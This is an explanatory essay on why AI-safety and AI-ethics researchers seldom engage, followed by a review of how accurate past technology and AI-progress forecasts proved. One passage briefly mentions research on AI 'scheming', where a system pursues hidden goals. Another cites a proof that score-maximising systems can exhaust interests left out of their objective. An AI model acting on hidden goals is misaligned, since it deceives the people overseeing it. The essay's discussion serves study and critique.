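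Roytburg and Miller also state in their abstract that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the camps. Their detailed results give this figure for authors, not papers: the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between the camps. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. A few people with many co-authors connect the whole network, so their importance reveals little about the gap between safety and ethics.

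The lengths of the chains are more informative. The table shows how many pairs of authors a chain of a given length can connect.

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 links | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 links | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 links | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

With five links, a safety author and an ethics author are slightly more likely to be connected than two ethics authors are. Of the mixed pairs, 16.9 per cent are connected, compared with 21.5 per cent if the labels were random, so the gap is real but modest.

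The data also leave out most of the people in this dispute. The safety keywords include "jailbreaking" (tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules), so many authors counted in the safety camp may have no opinion about human extinction. Historians and sociologists of technology rarely publish at machine-learning conferences. They are probably further from AI-risk researchers than AI ethicists are, but Roytburg and Miller's figures can't measure how much further.

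### How the AI-risk community keeps going

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published a study of the AI-risk community in *First Monday*, the journal that carried the TESCREAL paper. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) summarises a talk in which Ahmed described four practices that sustain the community. Members discuss ideas on forums such as LessWrong and get career advice online. A more selective site, the AI Alignment Forum, substitutes for a journal, and its moderators decide who counts as an expert. Forecasting gives people a reason to join, especially when AI improves faster than forecast. Research papers carry the community's ideas to other computer scientists, and large cash prizes attract outsiders.

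Other academic fields also have journals, prizes and shared assumptions, but newcomers to AI safety can do an unusual amount without leaving the community. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes young researchers who can train, find funding and publish within it. Ahmed's account explains how the community holds together and why a sociologist's journal article may never reach it, but not whether the community is right about AI. Ahmed also suggested that AI ethics researchers could learn from its success at recruiting people.

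### "Democratising Risk"

In December 2021 two early-career researchers criticised their own field, the study of existential risk. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) agreed that people should study human extinction but objected to what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism and strong longtermism with total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being.

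Cremer and Kemp thought that few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They granted that an unpopular view may be correct, but thought it dangerous for a small group to define catastrophe for everyone. Ord had proposed that humanity should first make itself safe and then reflect at length on its potential. Cremer and Kemp replied that nobody can identify the threats to that potential without some idea of what it is.

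Cremer and Kemp also asked why researchers who blame new technology for most of the risk so rarely discuss stopping it. Bostrom and Ord preferred "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp doubted that anyone could tell years in advance which were which, or that adjusting the order of inventions across the world would be easier than banning a few of them. They noted that the field was more willing to restrict dangerous biological research than AI, and suspected that researchers were protecting AI because it was central to the techno-utopian future they wanted to see built. As evidence that bans can work, they cited a 1976 treaty against the military use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research on it.

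Cremer and Kemp also feared that governments would use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers. The threat of nuclear war had already led the United States to let one person order a nuclear attack. They recommended separating the scientific study of what could kill everyone from the ethical question of which future is best. They wanted researchers to copy climate scientists, who study a society's weaknesses and response as well as the hazard. They also wanted researchers to put their policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

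Cremer described the paper's history in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. The paper had gone through 28 versions and more than twenty reviewers, and she and Kemp had chosen about half of the reviewers because they were likely to disagree. She wrote that some senior scholars had tried to prevent publication, mostly because they feared it would offend funders, though she and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified. The two had lost friends and collaborators over the paper.

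William MacAskill wrote that he was sorry about what had happened and offered to help pay for further criticism. Commenters from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, said that the paper would not count against its authors and that the people who had warned them did not speak for the organisation. These replies are good evidence of what the funders intended, but people can censor themselves without being told to by a funder. One commenter stayed anonymous, saying that open disagreement would "probably destroy any prospects" of a job in the movement.

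Other commenters addressed the argument. One, Rubi, thought the paper covered too much, asserted more than it argued, and ignored the case for differential development. Another asked how the United States, China and Russia would all give up a useful technology without the kind of global governance that Cremer and Kemp distrusted. Several said the paper misrepresented Bostrom, who had discussed mass surveillance as an answer to a hypothetical danger and had described its risks at length. Cremer and Kemp replied that Bostrom's article appeared in a policy journal and included a box of policy implications, so readers could reasonably take it as advice. They also said they had meant to list open questions, and that critics could not have both a narrower paper and more counterarguments.

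A treaty on weather warfare was a weak answer to the question about rival powers, because AI is far more useful to armies and companies than artificial rain. But the complaint about bans was a good one. Many people in the AI-risk community have since come to support the idea, as the 2023 letter calling for a pause showed, though there is no evidence in the episode that Cremer and Kemp persuaded them.

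Cremer was still critical in 2023, when she recalled in *How effective altruists ignored risk* that disagreeing with the movement's core assumptions had become "rather exhausting". Cremer and Kemp's paper did eventually appear within the field, as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* in September 2024.

### Money and careers

AI-risk researchers and their critics seldom engage partly because they have separate funding and careers. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the effects of advanced AI, according to Transformer, which it also funds. Many people who receive such grants live near one another in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, some said they already worked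 with everyone they wanted to talk to. The head of one research group said that three months in AI is like three years elsewhere. At that pace, a historian who spends five years on a book has little chance to contribute.

Readers of the article objected that this picture was out of date. In a comment that Transformer published with the article, one pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in grants to attract academics and had found twice as many good projects as it could fund. The same reader said that most people who complete a leading AI safety training programme now publish at major conferences. However, these efforts bring in mostly computer scientists and few sociologists.

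David Thorstad's career suggests that working in the same place helps researchers and their critics engage. He criticised longtermist calculations while employed at the Oxford institute where Greaves and MacAskill worked, and later edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Greaves. Cremer and Kemp were also insiders. That got them twenty reviewers and a reply from MacAskill, but it also meant that the people they criticised could affect their careers.

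### Numbers and proposals

Thorstad also kept the longtermists' calculation and questioned one assumption in it, so they could answer by defending a different number. Cremer and Kemp doubted that such numbers should be used at all. Ord had put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. Newspapers repeated the figure, and readers often took it as the chance of extinction. Cremer and Kemp saw no way to judge its accuracy and thought that such figures make personal values look objective. A forecaster who accepts this objection has to give up part of the method, which is much harder than changing an input.

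This difference explains the distance between forecasters and historians, but it is a poor explanation for AI ethics, where many researchers are statisticians or computer scientists. Buolamwini and Gebru's study of face-recognition programs, for example, consisted largely of error rates.

Another complaint is that the critics' advice is too vague to follow. Roytburg and Miller call this the "scoping argument". An engineer who hears a demand for justice may not know what to change in a model. Similarly, when Cremer wrote in a post that the movement should break up its big funding bodies, a commenter asked who could do that, given that most are private foundations.

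The complaint is fair in such cases, but a general criticism can sometimes be turned into an experiment, as happened with the question of who chooses an AI system's values. Anthropic trains its models to follow a written list of principles drawn up by its own staff. In a project that Valenzuela and Harding describe, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them. They then trained one model on the public's list and another on the company's. The two performed equally well, and the public's version was slightly less biased on a standard test. People who heard about this work and a similar project at Google DeepMind still asked whether a private company should be running democratic exercises at all.

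### Tone, causes and track records

Both sides have been rude. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe critics who accuse the founders of AI safety of bad intentions, and safety researchers who dismiss AI ethics as not technical enough or too unimportant to humanity's long-term future. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think such exchanges put off newcomers and people with mixed views. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, told Transformer that academics had been as suspicious of the AI-risk community as they would be of someone recruiting for a religion.

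Politeness might have helped less than one would hope, though. Some of Cremer and Kemp's reviewers found the paper hostile while others thought it too mild, and according to Cremer, the best predictor of a bad reaction was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. A later commenter wrote that Émile Torres had originally been a co-author, which may have affected how some people read the paper. Hostility also doesn't always stop people from arguing with each other. Yudkowsky and the accelerationists, for example, despise each other's views but answer each other constantly.

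The content of the criticism may matter more. Much of it explains why people came to fear AI, and someone who has that fear can accept the explanation without changing their mind, because where a belief came from does not show whether it is true. For example, an AI-risk researcher could find Ahmed's study interesting, agree with all of it, and continue the same work.

An explanation of why people hold a belief is harder to ignore when it identifies a mistake they may be making. Transformer quotes researchers who compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system pursues hidden goals, with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes. The ape researchers wanted to find language, knew one another well and read too much into what the animals did. The researchers who made the comparison take scheming seriously and want stricter experiments, which AI-risk researchers can run. Cremer and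 Kemp's argument about bans, Thorstad's about expected lives, and Gebru and Torres's about testing also do more than explain beliefs, so this account of why the two sides seldom engage covers only some of the critics.

Some AI-risk researchers may also have stopped listening because critics misjudged AI. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed AI-risk research as "very fringe", a judgement that looks poor now. Cremer and Kemp complained in 2021 that researchers ranked AI above climate change despite having far less data about it. They warned that a field looking for a single hazard that kills everyone "will end up writing science fiction". That warning is somewhat less convincing now that people can test AI systems for many of the dangers that were speculative then. Still, few critics published forecasts that anyone could score, and the divide was already obvious in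 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Supporting this explanation would require evidence that AI-risk researchers compare track records before deciding whom to read, and there is little sign that they do.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics often say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price, who helped found the Cambridge centre where Kemp worked, answers in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that people can care about both kinds of risk and about the connections between them. That leaves open the factual question of whether they do so in practice.

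Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk makes people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. People worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. The catastrophic headlines made them more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms.

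This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that a frightening headline pushes other worries out of a reader's mind. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a survey participant can worry about two things at once, but a minister with one bill to pass or a foundation with $10 million to spend has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly lists funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the questions that the experiments leave open.

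In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) examined each premise of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's immediate harms, and found the argument largely unsupported. Attention to immediate harms had not fallen as talk of extinction spread, and in some cases it had grown. This is evidence against the claim that immediate harms have dropped out of discussion, but attention to them might have grown even faster without talk of extinction.

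Whether AI-risk research takes money from AI ethics depends on where that money would have gone otherwise. If an effective altruist who funds AI-risk research would have bought bednets instead, AI ethics has lost nothing. A trade-off is more likely within a company's budget. In 2023 Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson wrote in *Science* that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. The Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?* reprints the passage. The timing fits the claim that AI risk distracts from existing harms, but companies might have made the same cuts simply to save money.

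### Attempts at a bridge

Lazar and Nelson concluded that technical work alone could not make AI safe, and called for a "sociotechnical" approach that also studies the people and institutions around a system. That November, Lazar helped organise a two-day workshop at Stanford for researchers from AI safety and AI ethics.

One talk there showed how a theorem from one field can support a complaint from the other. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT had proved, with Simon Zhuang, a result about machines that maximise a score covering only some of the things their owner cares about. If such a machine can raise its score by using up the things left out, it will keep doing so, and under mild assumptions the owner can end up arbitrarily badly off. Hadfield-Menell then supposed that each of these things matters to a different person. A system that counts the interests of nine people out of ten will keep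 gaining at the tenth person's expense, until that person is worse off than before. Valenzuela and Harding report that audience members doubted how well the proof's assumptions fit real systems, especially the assumption that the things people care about are independent of one another.

Other writers have tried to redraw the boundary between the fields. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose counting any research aimed at reducing harm from AI as AI safety, including work on bias and privacy. Researchers would then have to compare projects on their merits instead of by label. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, sees some use in leaving "safety" loosely defined, because groups that disagree about what it means can still use the term to cooperate. But a loose definition causes problems in law. Wang compares a White House blueprint that stressed discrimination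 with a Californian bill that stressed mass casualties, and notes that a model could satisfy either one and fail the other.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) connects present harms to existential risk by examining how present-day AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war or pandemics. For example, a recommendation system that spreads false rumours about a vaccine does harm now and could also make a future pandemic deadlier.

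Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for more such overlaps in the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. They found that both fields worry about opaque systems, results that others can't reproduce, and weak governance. They recommend starting with these shared problems and leaving deeper disagreements about values for later. This seems sensible, because an auditor checking why a model rejects certain job applicants and one checking whether it is hiding something both need to see how it reaches its answers. But the ethics papers came from just two conferences, and the study left out blog posts, where much of the argument about AI risk takes place.

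Historians and sociologists have no obvious place in a programme of shared technical problems. A more promising model for them may be the contact between two groups that disagree about the speed of AI progress. According to a reader's comment on Transformer's article, the AI Futures Project forecasters behind "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid change, have collaborated closely with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists, but their paper "AI as Normal Technology" draws on the history of technologies such as electricity to argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Forecasters can dispute this historical argument because it gives a timescale.

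## Old technology forecasts, scored

Historians and forecasters both cite earlier technologies when they argue about how fast AI will change the world. Collections of old forecasts let them count how often people correctly predicted how technology would develop. The best-studied collection comes from *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. The book, which made Kahn the leading figure in futurology, lists a hundred technical innovations that he and Wiener considered "very likely" by the end of the century.

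### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported how a panel of eight experts judged the hundred items. Each expert rated the items from 1 to 5, according to Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that came true, a 2 ("Okay") a good one that came true, a 3 "Not Yet", a 4 "Oops", and a 5 "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" About 45 items had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

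The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation (which appears on the list twice), mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence.

Albright also sorted the list into nine fields. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with no more than half in the other eight fields. Those include health, materials, defence and aerospace, according to Bell Labs' abstract of the study. Albright's explanation is that people in 1967 could already see computers becoming cheaper and more capable every year. Falling costs let more people experiment, which kept the trend going. People could see no similar trend in hibernation. Albright proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs support from other lists of forecasts.

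The count of 45 depends heavily on the judges and on how Albright combined their ratings. The experts largely agreed about satellite broadcasts but split over "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". One judge might count aerobics, while another might count only a technique that would have astonished a coach in 1967.

The averaging rule was also strict. If seven experts rated an item "Okay" and one rated it "Not Yet", the average was $17/8 = 2.125$ and the item counted as wrong. A single doubter could cause a forecast to fail unless another expert found it remarkable, which is different from finding it true.

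The futurist Andy Hines tried to score the same hundred items strictly. He found that 49 had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25 were close, so a judge who counted near misses could have reported 74. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, drew on the whole book, including its figures for population and power generation. Mullins could verify 32 forecasts, of which 12, or about 38 per cent, succeeded.

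Kahn and Wiener were far too confident by all of these counts except the most generous. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list. That statement is ambiguous, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 are probabilities of 17 to 83 per cent. If the first hundred were all more likely than that, Kahn and Wiener should have expected at least 83 to come true. However, they also said that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

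### What counts as coming true

Other researchers have scored very different collections of forecasts. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) checked predictions Americans made in those decades. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. Mullins used forecasts from 16 reports dated 1964 to 2000, most of them by governments or international bodies. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) covered the non-fiction predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

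| Study | Forecasts scored | Years ahead | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Various | Under half |
| Albright | 100 | Up to 33 | About 45% |
| Leech | 389 | 30 or more | 44% |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 or more | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 30 | 76% |

Kott and Perconti's high figure is due in good part to their scoring rules. They left out vague statements and gave partial credit. They counted a technology as available if, by 2020, anyone in a developed country had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally, even if no army had adopted it. Another rule tended to lower the figure. When a forecaster had written that something was possible provided the research went well, Kott and Perconti removed the condition and scored the statement as an unconditional prediction.

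Mullins was stricter about dates. An event had to happen within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 1996 about 2020, that means between 2013 and 2027. If the forecast weapon arrived in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but Mullins would not. The rule can also count a forecast as a success when it was wrong about the predicted year. A 1972 report predicted that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level that year was about 370, but it passed 380 around 2005, within the eight-year margin.

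The 30 per cent rule makes it hard to say how much accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead, because it allows larger errors in longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast can miss by three years either way and still count as correct, while a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) used this rule and found that shorter forecasts did better. According to Kott and Perconti, the success rate in that study was about 38 per cent up to ten years ahead and 14 per cent beyond that. Mullins, who had worked on the study, later compared forecasts of 10 years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years. He found no real difference in success rates, but the longer forecasts could still have had larger errors.

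A dispute about one study shows how much the dates matter. In 1964 RAND asked 82 experts what to expect over the following decades. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) reports that many of the predictions came true, such as artificial organs. Mullins scored the study at 16 per cent, one of the worst results in the sample. Both can be right, because 19 of the 58 expert forecasts in Mullins's main analysis had come true, but only 10 of them near the predicted date. Those 19 events happened on average six years earlier than the experts had expected. Some may have happened before 1964, since one forecast of a light rocket weapon for soldiers seems to describe the bazooka of 1942.

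Mullins concludes that forecasts based on trends are more accurate than those based on expert opinion. The trend forecasts did well, and 48 per cent of those that used numbers succeeded. But the figure for experts comes almost entirely from the RAND study, so it is weak evidence about experts in general. Wise offers broader evidence against expert forecasts, finding that technical expertise made little difference to accuracy and that expertise in the particular subject made none.

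Kott and Perconti provide some of the evidence that Albright's explanation lacked. In their study, forecasts about sensors, communications and computing scored 87 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent for those about weapons, armour and vehicles.

### Three novelists and a harsher judge

Holden Karnofsky, then joint head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned Leech's scoring to find out whether anyone should take long-range forecasts of AI seriously. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky says he chose the three novelists because they were famous for their stories, whether or not their predictions had come true. Leech's team searched about a third of the novelists' non-fiction and none of their fiction.

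Asimov was right 44 per cent of the time, Clarke 47 per cent and Heinlein 32 per cent. The team also rated the difficulty of each prediction by how far it departed from what people expected at the time. Asimov got 10 out of 21 of the harder ones right, Clarke 14 out of 24 and Heinlein 1 out of 17. Karnofsky calls the three collectively "mediocre" but not hopeless, and thinks people who put more work into their forecasts should do better.

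A software engineer who reviewed a group of well-known futurists reached a much bleaker conclusion, scoring Ray Kurzweil at 7 per cent, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 per cent and the business author Patrick Dixon at 10 per cent.

Part of the disagreement is about whom to study. The engineer started from a list of futurists on Wikipedia and found that most of them applied one or two big ideas to everything. Kurzweil, for example, expected exponential growth almost everywhere, including in human life expectancy. The engineer gave a score of about 50 per cent to Steve Yegge, a programmer who had made predictions about his own industry, mostly five to ten years ahead. Yegge was hand-picked for his good record, but his score shows that the marking was not impossibly harsh.

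Scores still depend heavily on how the predictions are marked. Kurzweil's admirers counted 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and 12 more as only a year or two out, for a score of 86 per cent. The engineer checked the list they cited and got 7 per cent, mostly by holding Kurzweil to what he had written. Two other assessments that Karnofsky cites fall in between. In those, Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 were right about as often as wrong, and just over half of those about 2019 were plainly false.

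Karnofsky's figures also leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. Counting all 69 of these as wrong would lower the novelists' combined score from 44 to 37 per cent, which closes only a little of the gap. The predictions marked as correct are also open to dispute. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, "though a manned expedition will be in the works". Karnofsky gives him full credit, but a stricter judge could object that NASA had no approved expedition in 2014, although it was building a rocket with Mars in mind. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had AI models rescore some of Asimov's predictions. The models agreed with Leech's team on seven out of ten and were generally harsher.

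Karnofsky has shown that thoughtful people sometimes get surprising things right decades ahead, which is enough for his argument. The engineer's review is a better guide to how much to trust someone who promotes one big idea about the future.

### Machines and their effects

Wise found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Leech's team made a similar comparison possible by separating predictions purely about what technology would be able to do from those about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Subtracting the first group from Karnofsky's totals gives the following results.

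| | What technology can do | Economy and culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers did worse on the economy and culture than on technology. Their predictions about society do not seem to have been vaguer or harder to mark, since the team found 17 per cent of the technical predictions ambiguous or nearly right, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

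The historian Jill Lepore noticed the same pattern in a 1968 book about the world of 2018. *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (The Frailest Thing, 2018) reports her finding that people had since invented most of the machines the contributors expected, but most of those machines had "consequences wildly different from those anticipated". John Pierce, who had chaired the committee on machine translation, foresaw that people would send pictures and text over long distances and operate computers remotely.

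An engineer in 1968 could judge whether this was possible by looking at cables, satellites and the falling price of electronics. To foresee its effect on newspapers, she would also have had to guess who would sell the advertising. A technology's effects depend on laws, prices and habits, and on how people respond to one another. Scientific American makes a related point about Asimov, who expected large solar power stations in deserts and a worldwide campaign for birth control. Economic and political obstacles held back the solar stations, and opposition to contraception remained strong.

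The highest scores in these studies are all for forecasts about machines. Kott and Perconti deliberately ignored whether a weapon had changed warfare, and Albright's 80 per cent is mostly about whether certain kinds of computing and communication existed. Neither figure is evidence that people can predict how a technology will affect jobs or politics.

### Why the scores teach less than people hoped

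Luke Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study to find out how far Open Philanthropy could rely on long-range forecasts, and he was disappointed with the results. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) gives seven reasons why records of such forecasts are hard to learn from, and three apply to nearly every study here.

Many forecasts are too vague to score. The 1964 RAND study predicted a central store of data "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. That came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. The study also forecast "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer would count.

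Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. Someone who got half her predictions right judged well if she gave each a 50 per cent chance, but was overconfident if she gave each 90 per cent. Karnofsky accepts that people like Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, but denies that this shows they had nothing useful to say.

The third problem is the lack of a baseline, meaning the score that someone with no special insight would get on the same questions. Anyone can build an excellent record by making safe predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. Mullins tried to supply a baseline by calculating that a random guess would succeed 21 per cent of the time. But the calculation assumes that every predicted event eventually happens, and some, such as human hibernation, may never happen. Muehlhauser finds the calculation unconvincing. Mullins also claims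 that every method beat guessing, although the expert forecasts scored only 17 per cent. The statistical test failed to show that they were worse than guesses, which isn't evidence that they were better.

Center for Inquiry (1997) compared experts' predictions with those of psychics. It found that 16 per cent of the experts' predictions were hits, against 6 per cent of the psychics', a difference that could have been chance. With partial hits included, the rates were 35 and 14 per cent, a statistically significant difference. The two groups made different predictions, so the psychics may have chosen harder ones. Asimov, one of the experts, scored zero, which shows the risk of judging anyone by a handful of predictions.

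*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) avoids some of these problems. It tested models that gave a probability for each technical advance between 2005 and 2023. The baseline model used only four facts about a capability's past progress. Adding twenty indicators about products on the market made the forecasts worse in most years, and events that the larger model rated as highly probable happened less often than it predicted. This fits Albright's advice to look for sustained trends, and it suggests that knowing more about the current market can make forecasters more confident without making them more accurate.

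None of these scores accounts for inventions that nobody predicted. Asimov's score, for example, is no lower because he did not foresee the internet. Kott and Perconti consider failing to predict an invention just as serious as making a false prediction, because a country can lose a war to a weapon it never expected.

### One claim about AI, three base rates

Suppose someone claims that by 2046 AI will be able to do all of a company's routine accounting, and there will be half as many accountants as now. A college wants to know how likely this is before deciding whether to keep its accountancy course. A careful forecaster would start with how often similar claims came true in the past, then adjust that rate for evidence about AI.

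We assume the evidence is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it multiplies the odds by three. A starting probability of 45 per cent gives odds of $0.45/0.55 \approx 0.82$. The evidence raises them to about 2.45, a probability of 71 per cent.

| Reference class | Base rate | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All technologies (Albright) | 45% | 71% |
| Computing and communication only (Albright) | 80% | 92% |
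| Effects on the economy and culture (Leech) | 35% | 62% |

The choice of reference class changes the starting estimate by up to 45 percentage points, while the evidence changes none of the three estimates by more than 27. A more pessimistic forecaster could start from the 18 per cent success rate of Mullins's economic forecasts and end up at 40 per cent. Those include forecasts of national income and growth, so they are a poorer match for a claim about accountants.

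Each class fits part of the claim. AI is a kind of computing, which favours the 80 per cent if its costs and abilities keep improving as steadily as those of computers did after 1967. But the number of accountants is a social effect, which depends on what the law requires a person to sign and on whether companies ask for more accounting once it becomes cheap.

The forecaster should therefore split the claim in two. The whole claim cannot be more likely than its less likely part, so 80 per cent is too high a starting point, however good the software looks. The college cares mostly about the number of jobs, and its forecast for that part should start from about 35 per cent.

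## Forecasts of AI progress, scored

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. If that were true, AI forecasts would reflect only the habits of forecasters. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) seemed to confirm the joke. It collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some as old as the 1950s, and reduced each to a single median date. Most often, that date was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like old predictions that had already failed.

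The comparison between experts and non-experts came from a spreadsheet error. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column labelled "expert authority", which described how someone arrived at a date. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a prediction could therefore count as a layman, and a layman who quoted an expert could count as an expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. It means this dataset is not evidence that experts predict AI no better than anyone else, but it doesn't show that they predict it well.

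Armstrong also sorted the predictions by who made them. Researchers working specifically on AGI placed 54 per cent of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers. The joke therefore fits AGI researchers much better than the rest of the field.

Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, removed duplicates and survey results from the data, which left 65 predictions (*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*). If forecasters had agreed on a fixed date, the expected wait would have shrunk by a year every year. It hardly changed (its correlation with the year of the prediction was 0.13), which fits the joke. But people made most of these predictions within twenty years of one another, so this is a weak test. All six predictions from before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the median of thirty years, which would happen by chance only 1.6 per cent of the time ($0.5^6$).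 There was no support for a related joke, that people predict AI just in time to save their own lives, since age and expected wait were almost entirely unrelated.

Public predictions are also a biased sample, because people with a surprising date have more reason to publish it. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people tended to give dates up to about a decade later than public predictions did. In the clearest early example, published in 1973, the computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 British and American researchers how long it would take computers to match an adult's intelligence, and the median answer was fifty years. Herbert Simon's famous predictions were therefore a poor guide to what his colleagues believed, at least by the early 1970s.

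### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a school history essay. Scott Alexander, who later helped write the AI 2027 scenario, graded their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six others too late. They had expected AI to manage the history essay in 2023, the year Alexander thought it did.

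Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with mostly different researchers, and this time the forecasts were poor. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the new group expected and none came later. Some had already been reached before the survey. For example, the group expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but a program had reached that standard in 2019. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

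Alexander suggests that people answer such questions by choosing a number of years away that sounds reasonable. If "hard but not impossible" sounds like six years, a researcher will say 2022 when asked in 2016, and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the machine arrives in 2023, the first answer will look much better than the second, though both came from the same habit. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the typical date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if researchers had kept the same number of years away, and not at all if they had kept the same date. The answers also depended on the wording of the question. In 2016 the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but when Grace asked about every occupation instead, it was 2138.

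So the good result of 2016 was probably partly luck. It also looks worse now because of progress in mathematics. The first group expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066, and the second in 2037, but AI systems were doing it by 2026.

### What skilled forecasters expected

Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on politics and economics. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had a group of them predict AI scores on two standard tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on professional and academic subjects, and MATH has problems from school mathematics competitions. Ajeya Cotra, then a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy, described the results on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The superforecasters thought a score above 20 per cent on MATH by June 2022 was extremely unlikely, but the best model got 50 per cent. Steinhardt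 had expected even slower progress than they did, although his forecasts for the following year were quite accurate.

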